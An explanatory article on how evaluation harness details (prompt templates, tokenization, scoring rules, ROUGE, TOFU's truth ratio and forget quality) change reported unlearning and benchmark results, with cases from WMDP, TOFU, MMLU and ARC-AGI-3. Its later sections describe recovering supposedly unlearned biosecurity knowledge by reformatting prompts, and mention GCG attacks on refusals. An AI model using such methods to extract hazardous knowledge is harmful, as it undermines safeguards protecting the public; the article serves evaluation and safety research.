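# How evaluation harness details change reported unlearning and safety results

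## What an evaluation harness is and where its choices enter

An evaluation harness is the code, with its settings, that gives a language model the questions in a benchmark, marks the answers and combines the marks into a score. The benchmark is a file of questions with reference answers. The model is a checkpoint, one saved set of weights, which takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment. The file and the weights leave many choices to whoever writes the harness, so two groups can test the same checkpoint on the same benchmark and publish different numbers without either having made a mistake.

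Those decisions matter most when a low score is the good result. The clearest case is machine unlearning, in which researchers change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, for instance about dangerous pathogens, but keeps its other abilities. They then show that it fails questions it used to answer. In many safety tests, too, a low score counts as success. Only experiments can show how much of the published difference between methods comes from the methods and how much from the harness, but it helps to know first what a harness does with a single test question.

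### One question, from file to score

Many benchmarks use four-choice questions. A harmless example is "Which part of a cell makes most of its ATP, the cell's chemical fuel?", with the options (A) nucleus, (B) ribosome, (C) mitochondrion and (D) Golgi apparatus. The benchmark file stores the question, a list of four strings and a number indicating the correct one. The harness inserts the question and options into a prompt template, the fixed text around each question. One template might open with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about biology, put each option on its own line and end with "Answer:". Another might omit the opening line or include an instruction to reply with only a letter. The template's author also chooses the order of the options and whether to include a few solved examples first ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot").

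Developers train a chat model to receive messages inside a chat template, a set of special tokens and role markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends. The harness can wrap the prompt in that template or send the bare text, which may have been rare in the model's later training. A tokenizer then splits the input into tokens, the numbered units (words or parts of words) that the model processes. In many tokenizers, the letter C with a space before it and the letter C without one are different tokens with separate probabilities, so a stray space after "Answer:" can change which one the model is more likely to produce next.

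Log-likelihood scoring is one of the two main ways to get an answer from a model. The harness computes the probability that the model gives to each candidate answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model generate text. The candidates can be the four letters or the full text of the four options. With full text, long options tend to score lower unless the harness corrects for length, because the log-likelihood of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each of which is zero or negative.

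In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked each question zero-shot and took the letter with the highest logit among A, B, C and D as the model's answer. A logit is the raw value that a model computes for a token before turning it into a probability. Citing the sensitivity of language models to prompting, they standardized their prompts with lm-evaluation-harness, a public code library. This puts every method in their comparison under the same prompt, but it doesn't establish whether that prompt suits each of the resulting models equally well.

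The other way is to let the model write its answer. The harness then needs a maximum length, a rule for when to stop and a temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It also needs answer extraction, a way to find the chosen answer in the text. Suppose the extractor looks for the first capital letter between A and D, and the model writes "A mitochondrion does." The extractor reads the word "A" as option A, the nucleus, so the harness marks a correct answer wrong. For questions without options, the harness may measure word overlap with a reference answer, often by ROUGE-L, or use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the text.

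The last step reduces thousands of marks to one or a few numbers. A harness can average over all questions at once, or average within each subject and then across subjects, which gives small subjects more weight. It can report forgetting and remaining ability separately or combine them into one score, often with a harmonic mean.

### The models that unlearning compares

An unlearning experiment begins with a target model, the model before unlearning, and two bodies of text. The forget set is the data whose influence the method should remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence it should keep. Many methods fine-tune the target model on a loss with two terms,

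L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where the first term rewards the model for losing its grip on the forget set, the second punishes it for drifting on the retain set, and α sets the exchange rate between them. In the method of Li and colleagues, for instance, the forget term pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice, and the retain term holds its activations on ordinary text close to those of the original.

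The natural standard of comparison is a retain model, which is trained without the forget set. For a large commercial model, training one for every deletion request is too expensive, which is why people want unlearning. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by adding the forget set during fine-tuning, so that they can cheaply train a second model without it.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), provides profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs. Because the authors are invented, a model can have learned about them only from these 4,000 pairs. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained model on all the pairs, then has to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people).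 The reference is a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

TOFU has two main measures. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain model, with a maximum of 1. Model utility combines performance on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and facts about the world. Unlearning succeeds when forget quality is near 1 and utility has not fallen. The lowest possible score on the forget questions is therefore the wrong target, because a model that never met an invented author will still write a fluent guess that shares some words with the reference answer. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several competing methods had ROUGE scores well below the retrained model's on the forget data, and attributes this to responses that were mostly nonsense.

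None of the baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried unlearned effectively by these standards. TOFU has nevertheless become the usual benchmark for new methods, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed". But papers that use it may start from different models. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* fine-tuned its own target models from Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B, whereas *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* used the Llama2-chat-7B checkpoint released by the TOFU team. Such differences lie outside the harness, but they still enter comparisons of published TOFU scores.

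MUSE, which Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2024, uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. It tests whether the model can continue a passage from the forget set word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and, as a privacy test, whether an outsider could tell from the model's probabilities that the text had been in the training data. A fourth measure covers knowledge from the retain set, and two more track performance as the forget set grows and as deletion requests are made one after another. The retain model is again the standard of comparison. A successful method lowers verbatim recall and question answering on the forget set to about the retain model's level, and makes the probabilities look like those for text the model never saw. Lowering the probabilities too far fails the privacy test, because unnaturally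 low values also reveal which text was in the forget set.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 four-choice questions that Li and colleagues use as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and topics close to it, so that the team could publish them. The first version of the paper had 4,157 questions and a method called CUT, while the conference version has the smaller set and a method called RMU, so two papers that report WMDP results may use different question sets. The forget set is a corpus of biology papers and GitHub documents on the relevant topics, and the method never trains on the questions. There is no retain model to use as a target, because the knowledge is spread throughout the pretraining data. Success means accuracy near 25% on the questions, the rate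 of blind guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by a judge.

The first version gives these results for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers, and MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10.

| Checkpoint | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
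| Zephyr-7B, before unlearning | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| after LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| after SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| after SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |

Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to release. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. But both sets were tested with the same question-answering procedure, so the agreement does not show whether another procedure would have found more knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses this basic design, measuring forgetting by WMDP accuracy and preserved ability by MMLU.

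### What a low score can mean

If a harness mangles the questions when a developer tests a new model on mathematics, the score comes out too low, and the developer has every reason to look for the fault. In an unlearning evaluation, the same fault looks like success. An accuracy of 25% is equally consistent with a model that has lost the knowledge and one that still has it but no longer responds properly to lettered options.

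The LLMU row in the table shows how much a model's results can differ between two ways of asking questions. Its MT-Bench score of 1.00 is the lowest possible, which suggests that the model can no longer hold a conversation. Yet it chose the right letter on 59.5% of the biosecurity questions, only 6 percentage points (pp) fewer than before unlearning. Log-likelihood scoring did not require it to write anything. A harness that asked for written answers would probably have scored this checkpoint close to zero, and it would then have looked like the best in the table on forgetting alone.

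Utility tests are meant to catch such broad damage, and here they do, since LLMU also lost 13.3 pp on MMLU. They are much weaker at detecting local damage. If a method breaks the model only on prompts that resemble biosecurity questions, MMLU and MT-Bench scores stay high, and the WMDP score alone can't distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to output it. To look for knowledge that the model's output might not show, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's internal activations, on half of the questions. On the other half, the probes' accuracy was only slightly above chance. This is evidence against a merely superficial block, though the probes used only the activations produced by one wording of each question.

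Changing the harness can move scores in two ways, and a simple sketch separates them. Write the score of method m under harness h as

score(m, h) = q(m) + a(h) + d(m, h).

Here q(m) depends only on the method, a(h) is a shift that the harness applies equally to every method, and d(m, h) is any additional effect the harness has on a particular method. Within a study that uses one harness, a(h) cancels out of the difference between two methods, so this shift in level changes all the scores but not their order. The ranking changes only if the difference between the two d terms is larger than the gap between the methods and has the opposite sign. LLMU and SCRUB are 0.2 pp apart on WMDP-Cyber, so almost any method-specific effect in the opposite direction would swap them. CUT leads the next-best method on WMDP-Bio by 15.9 pp, so only a very large effect would change their order.

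A shift in level can still change a paper's conclusions. Claims about unlearning often compare a score with a fixed threshold, such as the 25% expected from random guessing, and a model can be on the right side of it under one template and the wrong side under another. The shift also stops cancelling when a paper compares its own scores with those of competing methods copied from earlier publications. Each score then includes the a(h) of its own harness, so a difference between harnesses appears in the table as a difference between methods.

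Changing the harness also differs from attacking the model. A tester who reorders the options or applies the chat template keeps the content of the question and makes a choice that any competent tester might have made, while an attacker searches for whatever input brings the knowledge out. Li and colleagues ran such a search with GCG, an algorithm that uses the model's own gradients to find a string of tokens that defeats its refusals. On one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, GCG succeeded against the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned versions were still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two prompts are very little evidence, and gibberish is again an ambiguous sign. Resisting such an attack also doesn't show that the original accuracy figure was a sound measurement. If an ordinary rewording recovers much of the lost accuracy, the figure was misleading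 even without an attack. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a tester who tries a hundred templates and reports the highest score has begun to search too.

### How large the effect can be: ARC-AGI-3

The best current example of how large harness effects can be comes from outside unlearning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

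ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, explains the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The weights and the games are the same in both.

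The models' ranking changes along with their scores. ARC Prize's *Results* table gives one figure per model, with GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 percentage points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon falls furthest, from 97.5% to 49.8%.

The effect of one harness setting can also depend on another. ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, so a researcher who saw only the adapted runs would have concluded that effort hardly matters. The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each setup, and those scores come from different effort levels. The gap is 45.1 pp at "high" effort and 35.9 pp at "max".

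These games run over many moves, so what a model can retain from one move to the next matters far more than it would in a single four-choice question. This example is therefore not a reason to expect a change of 30 percentage points from a new prompt template.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as the same minimal interface for every provider. OpenAI complained in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that this generic harness is not fitted to each model's features, as commercial developers' harnesses are. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Both positions are reasonable, since a standard harness compares models under equal conditions and a fitted one shows what a customer can get out of a particular model. But putting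 both kinds of figures in one column can mislead readers. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, an apparent gain of 92 pp in two months, while on the standard harness the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

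## How the same answer can receive different scores

The two ARC-AGI-3 setups differed in what a model could carry from one move to the next, so the models played differently. A harness can also change a score when the model's output stays the same. Evaluators must choose a rule for turning a set of probabilities or a sentence of text into a score, and several sensible rules give different results.

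### Four rules for one multiple-choice question

Here are made-up numbers for a question with four options. Each log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so values closer to zero mean more probable text.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the letter | −1.5 | −1.4 | **−1.2** | −1.6 |
| Log-probability of the full answer text | **−12** | −18 | −15 | −14 |
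| Tokens in the answer text | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean per token | −3 | **−2** | −3 | −3.5 |
| Log-probability of the text without the question | −13 | −20 | −16 | −19 |
| Gain from adding the question | 1 | 2 | 1 | **5** |

A harness that compares the letters records C as the model's answer. One that compares the totals for the full texts records A, and one that divides each total by the number of tokens records B. The last two rows are for a rule based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question raises the probability of each text, and a harness using that rule records D. If the correct option is A, the model scores a point under only one of the four rules.

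The total log-probability reflects the actual probability of the text, but it favors short options. The per-token mean removes much of that advantage but favors options with predictable endings. After "Golgi", for example, the word "apparatus" is almost certain, which raises the average. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, so some harnesses divide by the number of characters instead. PMI corrects for phrases that are common whatever the question. Comparing the probabilities of the option letters avoids the length problem, but it only works if the model can connect each letter to its option.

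*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared the full-text rules on 15 base models (models without instruction training) and ten benchmarks. No rule was best on every benchmark. Dividing by characters gave all 15 models their highest accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, while PMI did so on OpenBookQA, a science test.

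Full-text scoring usually uses a different prompt. In this "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, without the answer options, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) also tested a hybrid that lists the options without letters and then scores their full texts.

A harness can also give partial credit. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option ranks first and 0 otherwise, but Qian and colleagues also used the probability of the correct option as a score. In the table, the letter A has a probability of e^−1.5, or 0.22, so if A is correct, the letter score is 0 by accuracy and 0.22 by probability. An unlearning method may only push the correct letter from first place to a close second. Accuracy on that question then falls from 1 to 0, although the model's probabilities have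 hardly changed.

### Where the tokens fall

All these numbers depend on how the harness cuts the text into tokens. A list of options usually has "C." at the start of a line, while the answer comes after "Answer:" and a space. A letter with a space before it is usually a different token from the letter alone, so the model reads one token in the list and has to produce another. Gu and colleagues put a space before every letter in the list so that the two tokens match.

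A trailing space in the prompt causes a different problem. If the template ends in "Answer: ", the final space becomes a separate token. In training data, the space and the following letter are mostly fused into one token, so a separate space followed by a bare "C" is unusual. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) describes this as the partial token problem, in which the prompt stops partway through a token and the model gives an unexpectedly low probability to the rest. This can change which of the four letters scores highest, because their probabilities may not all fall by the same factor.

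To score a full answer, the harness must also identify where the prompt ends and the answer begins. It can tokenize the two together and then find the boundary, but a single token may combine characters from both sides. Tokenizing them separately and joining the results avoids this but can add unwanted tokens. Llama-2's tokenizer, for instance, usually puts a special start-of-text token before any text it receives. The blog post *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) describes how tokenizing answer endings on their own left a second start token in the middle of the sequence. A second start token can also appear at the front if the chat template already contains one and the tokenizer adds another.

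These faults are hard to notice because the text can look right to a programmer. In one case from *Tokenization Gotchas*, a set of practitioner's notes, the training data contained the tokens 6504, 13 and 32001, but the server that later ran the model left out 13, a line break. The notes recommend turning the tokens back into text immediately before they enter the model and reading the result.

Letter scoring has another weakness with chat models, which often begin their replies with words other than the answer letter. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a model gives "The" a probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply, and the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.004, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.001. If allowed to write a full reply, it would produce "The correct answer is C." A harness that compares only the probabilities of the four letters records A. That letter may have the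 highest probability of the four because "A" is also an English article that begins many sentences.

Tokenization has also caused problems in unlearning research. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared codebase for unlearning experiments, that users of TOFU's original Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 models ran into tokenization issues and poor model quality. Dorna and colleagues therefore trained new target models from Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A table that mixes TOFU scores from the old and new models compares different models as well as unlearning methods.

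Their configuration files also show how much a harness has to specify for each model. For Llama-3.2-1B, the harness applies the chat template, adds the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and fixes the date at 10 April 2025. Without a fixed date, a template that inserts the current date would change the prompt slightly every day. For Llama-2-7B, the harness skips the chat template and writes "Question:" and "Answer:" as ordinary text.

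### Three MMLU scores for LLaMA in 2023

The best-known dispute over such details began in 2023, when users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated and reported in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that three public programs for running MMLU marked answers differently.

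The original code from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. Stanford's HELM counted an answer as correct only if the right letter was what the model would write next. In Hugging Face's example, "Zygote" was more probable than any of the letters, so the answer was wrong under HELM but could still be correct under the original code. The January 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and its text.

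The table gives some of Hugging Face's results as percentages.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B is behind the two larger LLaMA models in the first two columns and ahead of both in the third. The ranking changes because the scores don't all shift by the same amount. From the original code to lm-evaluation-harness, LLaMA-65B's score falls by 14.8 percentage points and Falcon-40B's falls by 3.1, while Falcon-7B's rises by 9.6.

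The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference. lm-evaluation-harness also used a slightly different prompt, which left out the opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. A fault in how that version encoded the boundary between prompt and answer also affected the LLaMA models, and may be why they lost so much more than Falcon-40B.

The bottom row is the most relevant to unlearning because nobody had tried to remove any knowledge from GPT-NeoX-20B, yet its accuracy under letter scoring was 26.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the harness scored full answers, its accuracy was 33.3%. An unlearning researcher who saw only the first number might well mistake it for successful forgetting. A score near chance under letter scoring may therefore not be near chance under another rule. The higher score doesn't prove that the model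 knew the material, though, since full answers can contain clues, such as a more natural wording of the correct option.

### What has changed since

Contributors to lm-evaluation-harness rewrote its MMLU code to resemble the original and match its scores, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. The harness's developers later drew on their experience to write *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents common failures and recommends ways to make evaluation more rigorous.

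Even after agreement on the code, model developers were still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, which made the scores hard to compare, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). In response, Stanford ran models with simple standardized prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

Reported scores also change when they are rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. In a forum post, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user reports getting 18.61% for Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the leaderboard showed 9.57%. Rescaling from a 10% guessing rate explains the difference exactly: (18.61 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 9.57%. The same conversion, with WMDP-Bio's 25% guessing rate, would turn the 29.3% that Li and colleagues reported after unlearning with CUT into 5.7%, making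 the remaining knowledge look much smaller. Some versions of the formula also raise negative results to zero, which would hide an accuracy well below chance. In unlearning, such a low accuracy can be a sign that the model is avoiding the right answer instead of guessing.

OLMES is meant to set all such choices in advance. It specifies the prompt wording, five hand-picked examples for each benchmark, the questions to use and the rule to apply to full-text answers. Gu and colleagues motivate the standard with published scores on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which scored full answers, Llama2-13B had 59.4% and Llama3-8B had 60.2%. In Meta's documentation for Llama 3, which used letters, they had 67.6% and 78.6%. The gap between the models was 0.8 percentage points with full answers and 11 with letters.

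For ARC-Challenge, the standard uses full answers to score weaker models such as MPT-7B, and letters to score stronger ones such as Mistral-7B. This is sensible for base models, because the weaker ones often can't use the letters. After unlearning, a low letter score may only mean that the model no longer handles lettered options, so it would be more cautious to run both formats and look at the higher score.

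Two years later, Qian and colleagues still found large disagreements. They scored six small Norwegian models, which differed only in their training text, with two setups. One used full answers, accuracy and an average over task categories. The other used answer letters, the probability of the correct answer and an average over individual tasks. The setups also rescaled the scores differently before averaging. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. With no ties, that means 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 corpus was best in one ranking and worst in the other.

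Several settings changed at once, so this comparison doesn't show which one caused the problem. One change was that the second setup expressed each score as a distance from the average of all the models tested, so adding or removing a model changes every other model's score.

Qian and colleagues object that the OLMES settings were chosen by convention and by the accuracy they produce. They prefer settings under which scores rise steadily during training, stay clearly above chance and rank models consistently across checkpoints. By those criteria, full answers worked better for models with 2 billion parameters, and letters became competitive from about 7 billion. Several prompts and five solved examples helped at both sizes. These criteria suit a developer who wants to see ability grow, but they offer little guidance on which setup to trust when the developer hopes for a low score.

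### Word overlap

When a model writes its answer freely, many unlearning papers use ROUGE-L. It finds the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has L words, then

recall = L / (words in the reference),
precision = L / (words in the answer),
F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

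If a 20-word answer contains all of a 4-word reference, its recall is 4/4 = 1.0, but its precision is 4/20 = 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Depending on the metric, the harness can therefore report the same answer as complete recall of the forget set or as fairly weak overlap. Maini and colleagues use recall for TOFU, and so does *Replay What Matters* (2026), a more recent unlearning paper. A sample configuration in Dorna and colleagues' codebase instead uses F1 for MUSE's test of verbatim memory. Recall can rise but never fall as the model adds words to an answer, so it is also sensitive to the maximum answer length.

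Neither version weights words by importance. If the reference is "She writes in English", the wrong answer "She writes in French" matches three of the four words, for a recall of 0.75. The correct one-word answer "English" has a recall of 0.25. On a forget set, a model that gave the first answer would appear to have kept most of the fact, even though it got the only important word wrong.

This also happens with real data, because TOFU's answers are long and formulaic. Maini and colleagues measured ROUGE on samples of TOFU before training the models on its invented authors. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44, although neither could have known any facts about them. After training on the profiles, the models scored 0.98 and 0.87, respectively. A score of about 0.4 after unlearning may therefore reflect only ordinary phrasing.

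Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, propose using a judge instead. They give GPT-4o the unlearned model's answer and several candidates, which are the reference, some wrong answers and the retain model's answer. The judge picks the candidate closest in meaning, and the fact counts as forgotten unless it picks the reference. In an example from their own unlearning method, forgetting appears to have failed under ROUGE-L but succeeded under the judge-based score. That conclusion favors their method, but the arithmetic of the French and English answers supports their criticism of ROUGE-L. It doesn't show whether a judge detects knowledge reliably.

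### The definitions of TOFU's truth ratio

TOFU's truth ratio does not use generated text. It compares how probable the model finds wrong answers with how probable it finds a right one. For a question about the genre in which the fictitious Carmen Montenegro writes, the right answer is a paraphrase of the training sentence that gives historical fiction, and a wrong answer has the same wording with romance in its place. There are five wrong answers to each question. Maini and colleagues define the ratio as

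R = (mean probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the paraphrased right answer),

where each probability is first adjusted for length by taking the geometric mean over its tokens. They use a paraphrase because training may have inflated the probability of the exact original sentence.

Later sources use the name Truth Ratio for other formulas. Dorna and colleagues use right / (right + wrong), so a higher value means more remaining knowledge. They also attribute to Maini and colleagues a version that takes the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, but the TOFU paper of January 2024 gives the plain ratio. The smaller-of-two version appears in a bug report about TOFU's code, titled *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition*. Two invented cases show what the formulas do.

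| Formula | Right 0.2, wrong 0.1 | Right 0.1, wrong 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| wrong / right (the TOFU paper) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| smaller of the ratio and its inverse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| right / (right + wrong) (Dorna and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The model prefers the truth by two to one in the first case and the falsehood by two to one in the second, but the middle formula gives both cases the same score. A commenter on the bug report defends this formula by arguing that a model that has forgotten a fact should favor neither answer, so a preference in either direction counts against it. But real models that were not trained on TOFU do favor one answer over the other. Another commenter measured 0.759 for the base Phi model, and about 0.5 for models after fine-tuning or unlearning.

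The score also depends on how the probabilities of the wrong answers are averaged. The formula in *TULIP* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, uses the arithmetic mean, as the original paper does. The formula in *Replay What Matters* uses the geometric mean. Suppose the five wrong answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the right one has 0.08. The arithmetic mean is 0.10, which gives a ratio of 1.25. The geometric mean is about 0.072, which gives a ratio of 0.89. A ratio above 1 means that the wrong answers are, on average, more probable than the right one, so the two means lead to opposite conclusions.

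The same bug report describes a mismatch between TOFU's paper and code in the probability score for real authors and world facts, which is the correct option's share of the total probability. The paper uses the answers' unadjusted probabilities, while the code adjusts them for length. With the full-text numbers from the first table and A as the correct option, the share is 0.84 without the adjustment and 0.19 with it. Both this score and the truth ratio go into TOFU's model utility, a harmonic mean of nine measures. The TOFU team replied that they had fixed a bug and would revise the paper, so results from before and after the fix may not be comparable, even if both used the official code.

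### Forget quality and the number of questions

Forget quality turns the truth ratios into a single number by comparing the unlearned model with the retain model. The harness computes the ratio for every question in the forget set, once for each model, and then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the two sets of values. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most x, and let F_R(x) be the same share for the retain model. The test finds the largest gap between them,

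D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

Forget quality is the p-value of the test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the models.

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the gap D. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as 2·exp(−n·D²) for n questions per model. With D = 0.1, this gives 0.037 for 400 questions and 1.34 for 40. A probability cannot exceed 1, so small sets require the full series behind the approximation. The table applies these formulas to TOFU's three forget sets.

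| Forget set | Questions | Forget quality when D = 0.1 | D at which forget quality falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | 40 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 5% (10 authors) | 200 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 10% (20 authors) | 400 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

At the conventional threshold of 0.05, the same distance D from the retain model looks like nearly perfect forgetting on the smallest set and like failure on the largest. A harness that tested only 300 of the 400 questions to save time would get a p-value of 0.10 and cross the threshold without any change to the model. Comparing forget quality between TOFU's three sets therefore makes little sense. Reporting D next to the p-value would show how far apart the models are.

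TOFU's first baselines did poorly even on the 1% set, where the test is most lenient. Maini and colleagues never saw a forget quality above 0.01 there for Llama-2-7B. By their formula, D must have been at least about 0.36, which is a large gap.

A high forget quality is much weaker evidence than a low one, because failing to find a difference with 40 questions does not establish that there is none. The test also assumes independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, and each author accounts for 20 of them. Maini and colleagues also point out that a model producing gibberish may give similar, very low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so have truth ratios like the retain model's. They rely on the separate utility score to catch such cases.

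The choice of truth-ratio formula can affect forget quality. Dorna and colleagues' formula, 1/(1 + R), only reverses the order of the values, so D is the same as with the plain ratio. Taking the smaller of the ratio and its inverse can change D considerably. Suppose an unlearned model has R = 0.5 on every question and a retain model has R = 2 on every question. With the plain ratio, D is 1 and forget quality is practically zero. If the harness ran the test on the smaller of R and 1/R, both models would have 0.5 on every question, so D would be 0 and forget quality would be a perfect 1.

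Papers also report the same result on different scales. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) defines "forget quality" as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0 instead of 1, and a p-value of 0.037 becomes −1.4. It also reports that forget quality depends significantly on whether the harness uses the original or paraphrased answers as the reference.

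## Experiments that reformat the questions put to an unlearned model

A harness also sets the prompt, and the same weights can give different answers to different prompts. Several groups have taken checkpoints that had passed an unlearning test and, without changing the weights, changed the text around the questions, or their order or form. The forgetting often looked much weaker as a result. It is harder to establish whether the knowledge was still there.

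### A chat template and a start token

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is an unlearning method for models whose weights anyone can download. It pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, then trains the weights further so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily reverse the change. Its developers applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and released the result as TAR-Bio-v1. Under the official procedure, which uses a bare zero-shot prompt and letter scoring, TAR-Bio-v1 scored about 25% on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions, the rate expected from guessing.

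Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the same questions to the same checkpoint inside Llama-3's chat template. The model now mostly wrote free text that didn't necessarily start with an answer letter, so the probabilities of the four letters at the first position were a poor guide to its answer. Qi and colleagues so had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers extract the chosen option from the full response. Accuracy was above 45% with either method.

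The experiment tested two prompts, one with the template and one without, using three ways of finding the answer, and ran each of the six combinations with three random seeds. Under letter scoring, accuracy was 24.0% without the template and 35.4% with it. With the template in place, extraction added roughly 10 percentage points or more. The 11.4-point difference between the prompts under letter scoring is harder to attribute, because the templated runs also had an extra start-of-text token. Qi and colleagues separated the effects of the template and the token in a further test with letter scoring, which gave the following percentages of correct answers.

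| Prompt | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before unlearning | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Template only | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Start token only | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Both | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

For TAR-Bio-v1, the template alone adds 6.0 points, the start token alone adds 15.8, and the two together add 11.4. The largest rise under letter scoring therefore comes from adding just the start token, which has no content.

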